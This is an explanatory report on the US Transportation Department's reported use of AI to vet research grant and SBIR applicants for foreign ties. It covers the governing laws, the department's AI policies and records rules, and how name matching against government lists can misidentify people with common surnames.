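# AI screening of US Transportation Department research grant applicants for links to foreign adversaries

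## What was reported, and why agencies check grant applicants

The US Department of Transportation pays universities and small companies to do research on roads, railways, pipelines and other parts of the transport system. Like other federal agencies that fund research, it checks applicants for ties to foreign governments that could put the work at risk. Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the department is deepening its background checks on the people and organizations that apply for research grants, and that it uses artificial intelligence to look for links to potential adversaries. Such checks are part of research security, which aims to protect publicly funded research from theft, undisclosed foreign influence and misuse. US research law names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern, and the Secretary of State can add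 others.

Graham's article ran first in Nextgov/FCW, which covers government technology, and then on October 15, 2026 in its sister site Defense One, which covers the military. Defense One's headline refers to grant applicants, while the address of the Nextgov/FCW page refers to grant recipients. The difference may matter because screening applicants can stop an award before any money is paid, while screening recipients means rechecking people who already hold grants, where a mistake interrupts work in progress. It is unclear whether the department screens applicants, recipients or both.

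Much else is also unclear, including the tool's name and supplier, the records it searches, the office that runs it, when it came into use and how many applicants it has screened. Its output might be a score, a list of possible matches or a written summary. "AI" could mean a language model that reads résumés or software that compares names with a sanctions list, which make different kinds of errors.

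A few public records bear indirectly on this screening. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports a July 2026 speech in which Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was helping the department review its many grant applications, but it does not connect those reviews with foreign links. The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice for each set of records that staff search by a person's name or other identifier. As of June 2026, the Department of Transportation's *Privacy Act System of Records Notices* listed no notice named for research security or for screening grant applicants. The lack of an entry is weak evidence, because the list predates the October article, an older notice with a broad title might cover the files, and a check on companies alone would not need a notice. The Pentagon plans to have computers screen the academics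 it funds, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026), but that is another agency's program.

### The research money

Many of the department's research grants go to University Transportation Centers (UTCs), research groups based at universities. Mitchell (2025) reported in *How Transportation Secretary Will Help Trump Defund Woke Universities* that in December 2025 Secretary Sean Duffy was preparing to announce $33 million in new university grants. Duffy had dropped requirements that the schools fund diversity and environmental initiatives, and was also expected to revamp the program.

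Seven months earlier the department had cut off seven of the 35 centers. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Defunds Woke University Grants* valued the seven grants at $54 million, an average of about $7.7 million each. It said they served a "radical DEI and green agenda" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that was wasteful and ran against the public's transport priorities. These reasons did not concern foreign ties. One of the seven centers, at the City University of New York, had just begun to study how to protect bridges from ship strikes, nine months after a cargo ship brought down a highway bridge in Baltimore and killed six people, according to E&E News' *DOT purge of ‘woke’ programs halts safety studies*. A later court filing gave some detail on how the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, picked the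 grants to cancel. Those grants included projects on some of Duffy's own interests, according to Ogozalek and Marquette (2025), *Inside DOGE’s hunt for ‘woke’ transportation research funding*.

The 2025 cuts make it harder for outsiders to judge the AI tool later. The department also ends grants on policy grounds, so a rise in cancelled or refused university grants would be weak evidence of foreign links. Outsiders would need to know the reason for each decision as well as the number of grants affected.

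The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program funds research at small companies. Agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for the program, and Transportation is one of 11 that do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A companion program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), supports joint work between small companies and research institutions. Transportation is not one of the six agencies that run it.

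The department's SBIR awards are much smaller than its university grants. Its 2026 call for proposals, which accompanies the Volpe Center's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*, offers up to $200,000 for a six-month feasibility study (Phase I) and up to $1.5 million for up to two years of further development (Phase II). The Volpe Center, the department's research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, expected to make twelve Phase I awards. At the standard maximum, these would cost $2.4 million in total, less than a third of the average university grant that the department cancelled in 2025.

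The department also makes its SBIR awards only as contracts, which are legally distinct from grants, so an article about research grants, read literally, does not cover them. But journalists and officials often use "grant" loosely, and Congress has set out foreign-link vetting in most detail for SBIR. It is also unclear whether the AI tool is used on SBIR proposals.

### Why agencies vet, and what applicants must tell them

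Agencies vet grant applicants out of concern that a foreign government could gain from American research money without the funding agency knowing. A professor might hold a second, undeclared post abroad and duplicate the project there. A start-up might develop a sensor with federal money and then license it to a company that supplies a foreign army. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in a notice on its November 2026 audit, *Small Business Research Programs*, that foreign adversaries may exploit research funding for small businesses. The audit itself covers how agencies respond. Money is hard to trace once it has been awarded, and GAO's *Research Security* (2024) found it challenging even to determine whether federal research funds had gone to a foreign entity of concern, a category that includes terrorist organizations and people under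 US sanctions.

Agencies therefore do most of their checking before they make an award. An applicant first submits a disclosure, a required statement of outside jobs, affiliations, funding and foreign ties. The agency then checks that statement and the applicant's background in a due diligence review. The Energy Department, for example, conducts this review before it selects a proposal, may review the project again later, and doesn't publish a table of risk levels that would show applicants how they would be rated, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

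A review of this kind looks for ties that the rules forbid and for ties that the rules allow but the applicant left off the form. A visiting professorship in Beijing, for example, may be acceptable if the applicant disclosed it but a serious problem if they didn't. Finding an omission requires comparing the form with an outside record and being confident that both refer to the same person.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on January 14, 2021. It directs agencies that fund research to require principal investigators (the scientists who lead projects) and other key staff to disclose their positions and affiliations, their current and pending funding from any source, foreign or domestic, and any participation in foreign talent recruitment programs (foreign state programs to recruit scientists). Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year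 in federal science funding must also run a research security program that covers areas such as cybersecurity and foreign travel. The memorandum banned federal personnel from joining talent programs. University scientists had to declare membership, but declared membership did not in itself disqualify them from funding. Two weeks earlier, Congress had included a similar requirement to disclose research support in the annual defense authorization act, so the obligation also has a basis in statute.

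**The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.** Congress went further here and drew a hard line around talent programs that it classes as malign. The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both:

- It offers something of value, such as pay, research funds, travel or a title, in exchange for conduct on a statutory list. The list includes passing on intellectual property without authorization, recruiting other researchers into the program, hiding the arrangement from the home institution and being unable to leave the contract.
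- The sponsor is a country of concern or an entity based in one, or else the program or institution appears on lists that the Defense Department keeps.

The rule applies to "covered individuals", the people who contribute substantively to a project and whom the agency designates. Each must certify, when applying and every year of the award, that they do not belong to a malign program. They must also certify that they completed research security training within the year before applying. Employers must certify that their staff know the rule. The Act protects publishing, conference travel and similar international activities as long as a malign program does not fund them. It also forbids agencies from applying these rules in ways that target or stigmatize people for their race, ethnicity or national origin.

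These duties apply to agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research. The Act almost certainly binds the Transportation Department. The department runs an SBIR program, which Congress requires only of agencies that spend about that much or more, and its SBIR solicitation uses the Act's definition of a covered individual.

**The small-business laws of 2022 and 2026.** The SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022 required each participating agency to set up a due diligence program and each applicant company to disclose its foreign ties. The company must report owners and key people in foreign talent programs; joint ventures, subsidiaries and investors connected with a country of concern; and technology it recently sold or licensed there.

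The 2022 Act also required agencies to refuse funding to a company if it had a tie to a country of concern and that tie caused a problem, such as a conflict of interest, duplicated work, a failure to disclose or a risk to national security. Three kinds of tie counted: an owner or covered individual in a malign talent program; a parent, subsidiary or other business entity located in the country; or an owner or covered individual affiliated with a research institution there.

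The U.S. Congress's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), which became law on April 13, 2026 and ended a six-month lapse in the programs, removed the second condition. Any one of the three ties is now grounds for refusal by itself. Under the old rule, finding an affiliation with a Chinese university opened an inquiry, and an official still had to decide whether the affiliation did any harm. Now an application can be refused because of the affiliation alone, so a tool that attaches the wrong affiliation to an applicant does more damage than it would have in 2025.

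Under the new law, an agency must also refuse a company with a security risk that connects it to anyone on one of eight government lists, a security risk whose primary source is classified, or any other security risk that the agency thinks warrants denial. Several of the lists concern Chinese military companies and military buyers. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports and includes some Chinese universities. Two lists deal with telecommunications equipment, and two with forced labor. Computers have matched names against published lists for decades, but deciding whether a small company has a risk "connecting" it to a listed firm is a different task, because the connection may run through an affiliate and the section sets no standard for how close it must be.

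The law firm Wiley took a calmer view in a client alert, *SBIR STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider*, which described the security provisions as largely formalizing due diligence that many agencies already did. That description is fair for the reviews but fits the grounds for refusal less well, because those changed in substance.

The Transportation Department's university grants fall outside the small-business laws. A UTC professor who declares an unpaid post at a Chinese university, outside any malign program, breaks no rule in the CHIPS Act by holding it. But if the lead scientist of a small company holds the same post, that is a statutory ground for refusing the company an SBIR award.

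### What the department asks of small businesses

The June 2026 solicitation, issued seven weeks after the new law, is the most detailed public account of how the department checks applicants for foreign ties. For each proposal, a company must complete a separate online form on its ties to China and other foreign countries by the closing date. Covered individuals include the principal investigator and all key personnel, among them subcontractors and consultants. The department can designate more people during negotiations or after the award. The research must take place in the United States unless a contracting officer approves a rare exception in writing.

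The department then reviews eight matters:

- cybersecurity practices;
- patents;
- employees;
- foreign ownership, including the debts and other financial obligations of the company and its people to anyone abroad;
- affiliations of owners and key people with entities in a country of concern;
- investment from such countries;
- technology licenses and joint ventures there;
- other business relationships there.

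The items come almost word for word from the statute. The last four describe links that a reviewer could in principle confirm or rule out. "Patent analysis" and "employee analysis" are not explained, so an applicant cannot tell what would count against the company. The Volpe Center names two inputs to the review, the disclosure form and the proposal. The statute also requires agencies to examine any relationship with the listed entities and allows them to consult the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement.

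The solicitation is milder than the underlying law on one point. It states that foreign involvement or investment "does not independently disqualify" a company, but that failing to disclose it may. This is accurate for a company with a Canadian investor, but hard to reconcile with the amended statute for one with a subsidiary in China. A company that relied on the solicitation alone could misjudge its chances. Companies can spend part of a small supplementary allowance, up to $6,500 in Phase I, on outside help, including screening for possible foreign involvement.

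The checks continue after the award. A company must report any change to its disclosures within 30 days, and in Phase II it must file a new form before it receives more than half the money. The department will demand repayment if the company made a material misstatement that the department considers a national security risk, or if a change of ownership creates such a risk.

If the security review finds that a company poses an unacceptable risk, its proposal is rejected, even if the technical reviewers rated it highly. The department aims to recommend awards within 90 days of the closing date (by early October in 2026), so it has to vet the companies it intends to fund within that time, alongside the technical evaluation.

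A company that the department refuses by mistake has few ways to find out why. Congress requires agencies to have a process for notifying companies of a security finding and its basis, but the notice is at the agency's discretion and subject to national security. Agencies must also make clear that a refused company can apply in later rounds. Under the department's solicitation, companies will receive a summary of ratings on the technical criteria, available for ten days, and perhaps some comments from the evaluators. Funding decisions are final and will not be reconsidered. A company whose engineer shares a name with someone on the Entity List could therefore lose the award without a chance to point out the error.

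## What official documents say about the department's use of AI

The Transportation Department has general rules for its own use of AI, and most of them would apply to any tool that screens grant applicants. The most detailed rules are in an internal order, DOT 1351.41, in which the Department of Transportation (2026) tells its staff how to buy, use and retire AI. Under the order, staff may by default use AI as far as is practicable and lawful.

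It is unclear when the order took effect. The copy on the department's website is dated August 26, 2026 in its heading and ends with an image of Secretary Duffy's signature, but its effective date reads "JULY XX, 2026", a placeholder. No other signed copy appears to be public. Most likely, Duffy approved the order and the placeholder was left in by mistake, since a working draft would not normally carry a signature. However, the reference list suggests an early draft, because it cites the 2017 data management policy "or later version", although the department cancelled that policy in a companion order on data, the Department of Transportation's *DOT 1351.34A* (2026), which it posted in July.

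The date of the order matters because offices have up to six months from then to report AI they were already using. The deadline is in late February 2027 if counted from August 26, or in January if counted from July. An office that was already screening applicants when Graham's article appeared in October 2026 could therefore have been within the rules without having reported the tool even to the department's own AI officials.

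### How the order would apply to grant screening

The order covers AI that department employees and contractors use on the department's information systems. This clearly includes a language model on the department's network. It is less clear whether the order applies if a supplier runs the searches on its own computers and sends the department a finished report.

National security systems are exempt. Federal law defines these as systems that handle classified information or serve functions such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The tool would not be exempt just because looking for links to foreign adversaries has a national security purpose. A tool that searches published papers and company registers would not normally qualify, but one that also used classified intelligence might. The small-business laws allow agencies to consult the intelligence agencies.

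The main safeguard for applicants is a rule on human review. When staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", a qualified and responsible department employee must review and validate the results, so a contractor's check would not be enough. A letter refusing a grant would probably count as a final action document, though the order does not define the term. The rule might not cover earlier steps. If a program manager sets flagged applications aside before the technical panel meets, there may be no final document that relies on the flags, and therefore no duty to validate them.

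The order also doesn't specify what validation involves. An employee could claim to have validated a result after opening the original record and confirming that it concerns the right person, or after only reading the tool's summary and finding it plausible. The second is a real risk because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Another clause requires the chiefs of the department's contracting offices to ensure that AI is appropriate when it is "used in contracts and financial assistance agreements". Financial assistance includes grants, so the clause covers the university centers as well as the small-business contracts. It could apply to AI that helps staff choose who gets an award, or only to AI that is part of the agreement itself. The first reading is more plausible, because the order elsewhere excludes AI that funding recipients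 use. However, there is no standard for what is appropriate, and a contracting chief could approve a tool without asking for its error rate.

The Department of Transportation gives its own employees stronger protection than it gives grant applicants. In personnel matters, its lawyers must ensure that the use of AI meets due-process requirements and standards of evidence, and that nobody treats AI output as an independent factual finding or a judgment of someone's credibility. The order has no such rule for applicants. A similar rule would stop a reviewer from treating "possible undisclosed affiliation" as a fact until someone had confirmed it.

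An office can ask for a waiver from the order for a particular use if it has a "compelling business reason". It must explain the reason, state how long the waiver should last and set milestones for complying later. The chief data and AI officer then decides in writing. The order requires the officer to give reasons for a denial but not for an approval.

### Deletion after seven days

The department's systems automatically delete generative AI prompts and outputs after 7 days. AI platforms are not approved for storing records, so staff must copy any output that is an official record into a proper recordkeeping system before it is deleted.

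This could make a denial much harder to contest. For example, a small company might have met the July 7, 2026 deadline for SBIR proposals, and a reviewer might have put its engineers' names into a language model in August and received output listing an undeclared post in Wuhan for the lead engineer. The department aimed to recommend awards by early October, so the output would have been gone weeks before the company heard anything. The file might contain only the reviewer's conclusion. The company could deny that the post existed, but it could not find out whether the model had misread a web page, confused two people with the same name or invented the post.

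The prompt also matters because it shows whether the reviewer asked the model to compare two documents or to look for anything suspicious. Running the query again is a poor substitute for a saved record, since suppliers update their models and web pages change. A Freedom of Information Act request would usually come too late, because agencies normally have 20 working days to respond and can release only what they still hold.

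One argument for a short retention period is that it limits how long false allegations about named scientists remain in government computers. An output that supported a refusal is probably an official record, in which case deleting the only copy would breach the order. The bigger problem is the loss of material that nobody regards as a record at the time, such as flags that a reviewer dismissed, searches that found nothing and earlier prompts that produced a different answer. An auditor would need this material to work out how often the tool is wrong. The seven-day rule applies only to generative AI, so the logs of a conventional name-matching program would follow the department's ordinary retention schedules.

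### Looking for the tool in public records

The order requires a public inventory of the department's AI uses. The department last modified the current version, *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (Department of Transportation, 2026), on October 22, 2026, a week after the Defense One article. ("Super Intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" in the older list's title.) But the inventory covers October 1 to November 15, 2025, so it would not include a tool adopted in 2026. The older list, first issued in March 2022 (Department of Transportation, 2022), runs only to January 28, 2026. The catalog descriptions of both lists are general and name no individual tools, so they do not show whether either list includes applicant screening.

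Even an up-to-date inventory could leave the tool out. The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the reporting rules, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to certify some uses of ready-made commercial AI on a form instead of listing each one. A commercial due diligence product might fall under that exception. Agencies must still list every high-impact use individually, so how the department classifies the tool affects whether the public can find out about it.

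The department's AI strategy is no more specific. Its first part, *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, calls for AI to streamline "the entire grants management lifecycle". Its 13 example projects include planning snow plowing and transcribing pilots' radio calls, but none involves vetting applicants. The department also suggests using language software to spot new technologies in research and patent databases. Similar software could help with the "patent analysis" in the SBIR security review, but the strategy does not suggest this.

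DOT 1351.41 requires the chief information officer and the senior privacy official to approve any required privacy documentation before the department acquires AI. The department does not appear to have published a privacy assessment for a tool of this kind. As with the missing Privacy Act notice, there may be an innocent explanation, but the department may also have skipped the paperwork or kept it internal.

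The funding notices show what information a screening tool could examine. The Department of Transportation's *University Transportation Centers Program FY 2025 Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2025) opened a competition for five new centers, each a consortium of at least two American nonprofit colleges or universities. Applicants had to submit CVs for the center's director and key personnel, and the selection process includes a risk review. A CV lists the degrees, jobs and publications that a tool would compare with outside records, and a consortium can have many key people at several institutions. The department planned to make these awards on May 1, 2026, more than five months before Graham's article. If it kept to that date and introduced the tool later, any screening of these centers would have taken place after they received their grants.

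The Volpe Center now requires companies in the SBIR competition to declare any AI they will use in the work or deliver as a product, but it gives less detail about its own methods.

### Is grant screening "high-impact" AI?

OMB issued the government-wide rules on AI, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, credit, employment and other programs; and access to critical government resources or services. The interests can be those of an entity or an individual, so the definition can cover decisions that affect a university or company. The department put this definition into DOT 1351.41 and added hiring, promotion and discipline of its own staff as examples,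 but did not mention grants.

For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use;
- write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and rights;
- monitor the AI for errors and harm once it is running;
- train the people who operate it, and make sure that a person can step in;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
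- ask users and the public for feedback.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place for high-impact uses or stop using the AI.

Grant screening fits the definition in several ways. A refusal has a material effect on a company's access to a federal program. The search itself affects privacy because it gathers details of where named scientists have worked and with whom. The tool would also affect civil rights if it flagged people of Chinese or Iranian descent more often without good reason. The 2026 small-business law strengthens the case because it made a single affiliation enough for refusal. If a tool finds that affiliation and there is no other ground for refusal, its output looks very much like a principal basis for the decision.

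The department could reply that the tool only produces leads. If an official follows a lead to a university's staff page and confirms that the applicant works there, the refusal is based on the staff page. Research awards are also competitive, and nobody is entitled to one. A $200,000 feasibility study is hardly a "critical" resource like housing or disability payments. Refusing a university grant affects an individual scientist only indirectly, because the university is the applicant.

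Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Whether this use qualifies depends on how much the decision relies on the tool's output. The case for high-impact treatment is strong if reviewers work from the tool's summaries, and much weaker if they must confirm every flag in an original record. The case is also stronger for small companies than for university centers, where an official has to judge what a declared post means.

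Other agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive (2026), but FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in what they disclosed under that heading, so their practice offers little guidance. Two agencies could run the same screening product and classify it differently.

At the Transportation Department, the office that wants to use a tool makes the first assessment and enters it in an internal register called TrUCKR. The department's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) says the chief data and AI officer then reviews the assessment, consults a committee of specialists in safety, security, privacy and civil rights if the use may be high-impact, and makes the final decision. An office that disagrees can appeal to the department's AI governance board, but applicants have no part in the process. The Deputy Secretary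 chairs the board, so Steven Bradbury, who spoke in July about the use of AI in grant reviews, would lead it in any dispute over how to classify such a tool.

Before deploying a high-impact tool, the office must file an impact assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and the officer and the committee must approve both. The office must also be able to do the work without AI in case the officer suspends the tool. For grant screening, that means keeping enough trained staff to do the checks by hand.

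These controls might not apply in two cases. First, the department's technical barrier against unapproved AI protects its own production environment, and a service that staff reach through a supplier's website might bypass it. Second, the officer can waive individual safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver needs a written determination and must be certified again every year.

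### Notice, explanation and appeal

M-25-21 does not require agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, as the 2024 memorandum it replaced did. This weakens the appeal, because applicants who do not know about the AI have little reason to ask for a human review of its output. If the department classified the screening as high-impact, it would also need to change its SBIR rules, because it currently treats funding decisions as final.

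If a contracting officer doubts that a company meets the basic eligibility requirements, the Volpe Center lets the officer ask for clarification or more documents. If the doubt remains, the question goes to the Small Business Administration, a separate agency. The solicitation offers no comparable step for a disputed foreign affiliation, although a company could often resolve the dispute quickly with a letter from the institution concerned.

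The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people rights that do not depend on how the department classifies its AI. People can see the records an agency keeps about them in a system it searches by name, and can ask for corrections. The agency must keep the records it uses to make decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to them. It must also, as far as practicable, collect information directly from a person if that information could lead to a decision against them under a federal program. This favors asking a scientist about a suspected foreign appointment before relying on a web search. A person can sue over an inaccurate record that led to an adverse decision, but can win damages only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully.

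Only US citizens and permanent residents have these rights under the Act, so researchers on visas, companies and universities do not. Agencies can exempt classified records and some investigative files. The Act may not apply if staff file the results under a project or company name and never search them by a person's name. The Act's computer-matching rules require an agency to verify a match independently and give notice before it cuts off a benefit, but they concern payments to individuals and probably don't cover grants to universities or contracts with companies.

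Under the nondiscrimination clause of the CHIPS and Science Act, the department may ask about a job at a university in Beijing, but it may not treat a Chinese name or birthplace as a sign of risk. A tool can have that effect without anyone intending it, for instance if it confuses people who share a common surname and so flags them more often. The clause does not specify a test for such differences, though an impact assessment under M-25-21 should check for them. The clause covers only the Act's own research security rules. The SBIR reviews rest on a separate statute, so a small company might have to rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection instead.

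These documents all impose duties but cannot show whether staff carry them out. The evidence would be in internal records: the tool's entry in TrUCKR, its impact assessment, its test results and a count of the flags that reviewers confirmed or rejected. The Department of Transportation could publish most of this without identifying applicants, and its own statements give some reason to ask for it. In September 2025 the department said it had a strong governance framework but acknowledged that it lacked some of the technical capability to carry it out at scale, and that software to monitor high-impact AI automatically was still to come.

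## How automated screening for foreign links works, and the arithmetic of rare risks

Tools that screen research applicants for foreign links generally read the application, work out which real people and organizations it names, compare them with government lists, search public records for ties the applicant did not declare, and write up the results for an official. The Transportation Department has not described its own tool, which may skip some of these steps or do them differently.

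The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most fields of science, has published the fullest account of such a system. In its guidelines, NSF (2023) lists the databases it searches, the discrepancies it looks for and the searches it forbids. NSF built the system from general-purpose software and at that time used no off-the-shelf screening product. Commercial suppliers disclose less about their methods, and only in advertising.

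### Reading the application

The software first extracts the names of people, universities, companies and funders from the CVs, the disclosure form and the proposal. Seemingly trivial mistakes at this stage carry through to the end of the screening. Chinese names put the surname first, so a program may file Zhang Wei under "Wei". It may also attach a co-author's employer to the applicant or lose the end date of an old job.

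Dates matter because some rules cover only a fixed number of past years. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, considers the previous five years when it reviews an applicant's past affiliations with listed institutions. A visiting post that ended in 2019 falls outside that window, but a screening program that lost the end date could report it as a current job.

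### Deciding who is who

Suppose the applicant is Wei Zhang, a civil engineer in Ohio, and a search finds a W. Zhang at a university in Xi'an. The tool has to determine whether they are the same person, a task called entity resolution. It can wrongly merge two people and attribute someone else's job to the applicant, or wrongly treat one person as two and miss a real tie.

The standard method dates from 1969, when the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized earlier work by Howard Newcombe, according to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*. For each field that two records have in common, such as surname or employer, the method uses two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is usually a little below 1, because people change their names and clerks make typing errors. The other, u, is the chance that the field agrees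 when the records belong to different people. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives the formula for the weight of an agreement:

agreement weight = log₂(m / u)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. If m = 0.95 and 1 in 1,000 people share the surname, a match has a weight of log₂(0.95 / 0.001), or 9.9 bits, which multiplies the odds by 950. If 7 in 100 people share the surname, the weight is only 3.8 bits, which multiplies the odds by about 14. If the surnames disagree, the weight is log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), or about −4 bits, so a mismatch lowers the odds by about the same factor whether the surname is common or rare.

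A simple program doesn't make this distinction and uses a single average u for all surnames. Splink, a free record-linking program, can set u to the frequency of the particular name. In an example from Splink's *Term frequency*, two records agree on an uncommon first name, surname and date of birth, and each adjustment adds about 5 bits.

Wang and Li are each the surname of more than 100 million people in China, roughly 7% of the population, and about half of all Han Chinese share 19 surnames. Writing the names in Latin letters increases the overlap by merging surnames that differ in Chinese. For example, 张 and 章 both become Zhang.

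A match weight also needs a starting point, which *Intro to probabilistic linkage* describes as the probability that two records drawn at random are a match. The weights then raise or lower that probability. Suppose a database covers a million authors, one of whom is the applicant. The odds that a given record is the applicant's start at about one in a million, or −19.93 bits. Suppose also that a record matches the applicant's surname, a given name that 1 in 200 authors share, and a research field that 1 in 50 share, with m at 0.95 for all three.

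| Evidence | Rare surname (1 in 1,000) | Common surname (7 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | −19.93 | −19.93 |
| Surname agrees | +9.89 | +3.76 |
| Given name agrees | +7.57 | +7.57 |
| Research field agrees | +5.57 | +5.57 |
| Total, in bits | +3.10 | −3.03 |
| Probability of same person | 90% | 11% |

The evidence in the two columns differs only in the surname, but the record with the rare name is probably the applicant's and the one with the common name is probably a stranger's. The common-name match needs about 6 more bits of evidence to reach 90% probability, such as a past employer that only about 1 author in 75 shares. A matching email address would settle most cases by itself, since people rarely share one.

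Even 11% may be too high. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, but Resnick (2017) points out in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* that first and last names are not, because the distribution of names varies by ethnicity. If 1 in 50 people with the common surname have that given name, instead of 1 in 200, the probability falls from 11% to 3%.

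The source of the name frequencies also matters. Li ranks only 519th among surnames in the United States. A tool using frequencies from American records might set the frequency of Li at 1 in 5,000, and would give a match 12.2 bits instead of 3.8. When searching the staff pages of Chinese universities, it would overstate the odds by a factor of 350.

A reviewer may not see any of this, because many tools show only a score between 0 and 1. According to Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, which documents software for matching health records, the software's score ranks candidate matches but is not a measured probability, because the formula leaves out the starting odds. That formula would give the common-surname record in the table a score above 0.9999, although the record has an 11% chance of belonging to the right person.

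Instead of weights, NSF uses fixed rules to decide whether two records belong to one person. Any of these combinations appears to be enough:

- an email address with a first name, a last name or a department;
- a first and last name with a department or an institution;
- a permanent researcher number such as an ORCID iD.

Email addresses and researcher numbers are strong evidence, but the rule on names is much weaker for people with common names. Read literally, it would match two people called Wei Zhang in civil engineering departments at different universities. A stricter rule that required the same institution would fail to match a scientist's American record to a paper that listed only the Chinese university. NSF partly makes up for this by treating every discrepancy as "potential" until the scientist's institution or NSF's inspector general confirms it.

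### Comparing names with government lists

The tool also compares the people and organizations it has identified with lists that federal agencies publish. The 2026 small-business law names eight of these lists, and the Congressional Record (2026) shows which agencies keep them. The Pentagon checks university research proposals against thirteen, up from four before 2026, according to Michigan State University. Seven lists appear in both sets. The table shows the eight in the small-business law and two others that matter for scientists.

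| List | Keeper | What it covers | Small-business law | Pentagon research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Foreign companies, universities and people subject to export restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Military End User List | Commerce | Foreign organizations that supply or serve armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1260H list | Defense | Chinese military companies operating in the United States | Yes | Yes |
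| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Chinese defense and surveillance companies in which Americans may not invest | Yes | Yes |
| Section 889 list | Defense | Chinese telecommunications and video equipment companies | Yes | Yes |
| Covered List | Federal Communications Commission | Communications equipment and services that pose a security risk | Yes | Yes |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List | Homeland Security | Organizations linked to forced labor in Xinjiang | Yes | Yes |
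| Withhold Release Orders and Findings List | Customs and Border Protection | Goods and producers linked to forced labor | Yes | No |
| Section 1286 list | Defense | Universities, institutes and talent programs, mainly in China, Russia and Iran | No | Yes |
| Specially Designated Nationals List | Treasury | People and organizations under US sanctions | No | Yes |

The Section 1286 list is the most relevant to professors. It covers more than 100 institutions, including large general universities such as Fudan and Moscow State. The Pentagon is barred from funding fundamental research in collaboration with them, but the ban does not cover Transportation Department funding. A declared tie to Fudan would be a reason to question a University Transportation Center's application, but not by itself a reason to refuse it. The same tie would be grounds for refusing a small company, even if Fudan were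 on no list.

Matching an organization's name is usually easier than matching a person's, but the lists contain errors and ambiguous names. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* misspells Xi'an Jiaotong University as "Xi'an Jiatong", so a program that looks for exact matches in English would miss the correct spelling. The native-name entry for the Air Force Command College is the Chinese for "institution code" rather than the college's name. The list also gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University, but that is the English name of a separate university in the same city. A tool that compared only English names would wrongly flag a visitor to that second university, while one that compared the Chinese names could tell the two apart.

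Sometimes even a university's name in its own language isn't enough to identify it. The list includes China's National Defense University, which has the same English name as the American military's university in Washington. The list writes the Chinese university's native name in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, and Taiwan also has a National Defense University. A screening tool therefore has to check the country as well as the name.

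The law also covers "affiliates" of listed entities, which the lists often do not name. To find them, a tool must trace owners and subsidiaries through company registers, where typical errors include outdated shareholdings and confusion between companies with similar names. Xapien, a British company that sells background reports, offers this service to universities. It says its product maps board members, donors and partners, distinguishes between people with the same name, and can produce a report in minutes from only a name. Many people share a name such as Wei Zhang, so the quality of such a report depends on what else the software can find to identify the person.

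### Searching for undeclared ties

List matching catches only ties to organizations the government has already named. To find undeclared jobs and funding, NSF searches two large indexes of scientific papers, Scopus and Web of Science, and the US patent database. The agency looks for employers and funders that appear on a scientist's papers but not in the proposal, and for patents missing from project reports.

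A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. Papers often appear a year or more after the work, so they may list a job that the author has since left. A paper with five authors may acknowledge a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China that belongs to only one of them. A patent may list an inventor who left the company before it filed the application. In each case the tool has matched an accurate record to the right person but the resulting conclusion is wrong, so better name matching would not help.

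Some products search more widely. Dimensions (2024), a research database, advertises a tool that verifies disclosures and reviews research networks. Its parent company, Digital Science, says in *Securing the R&D Edge* that it can detect undisclosed affiliations and links to talent programs. Xapien also says it searches across languages. Foreign-language pages can show jobs that no English source mentions, but they are harder to interpret. A Chinese university may call someone a guest professor whether they work there every summer or gave one lecture, and may leave the page up for years. The Pentagon's definition of an affiliation includes unpaid, visiting and honorary posts, so both kinds of guest professor would count.

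Co-authorship is the easiest link to find and among the weakest. The Department of War requires mitigation if someone who wrote a paper with the applicant in the past five years is affiliated with a listed institution, but it says co-authorship alone is not a sufficient reason to deny funding. It uses the lists in force at the time of review, so a paper that raised no concern in 2023 can lead to conditions on an award in 2026 if the government has since listed the co-author's university.

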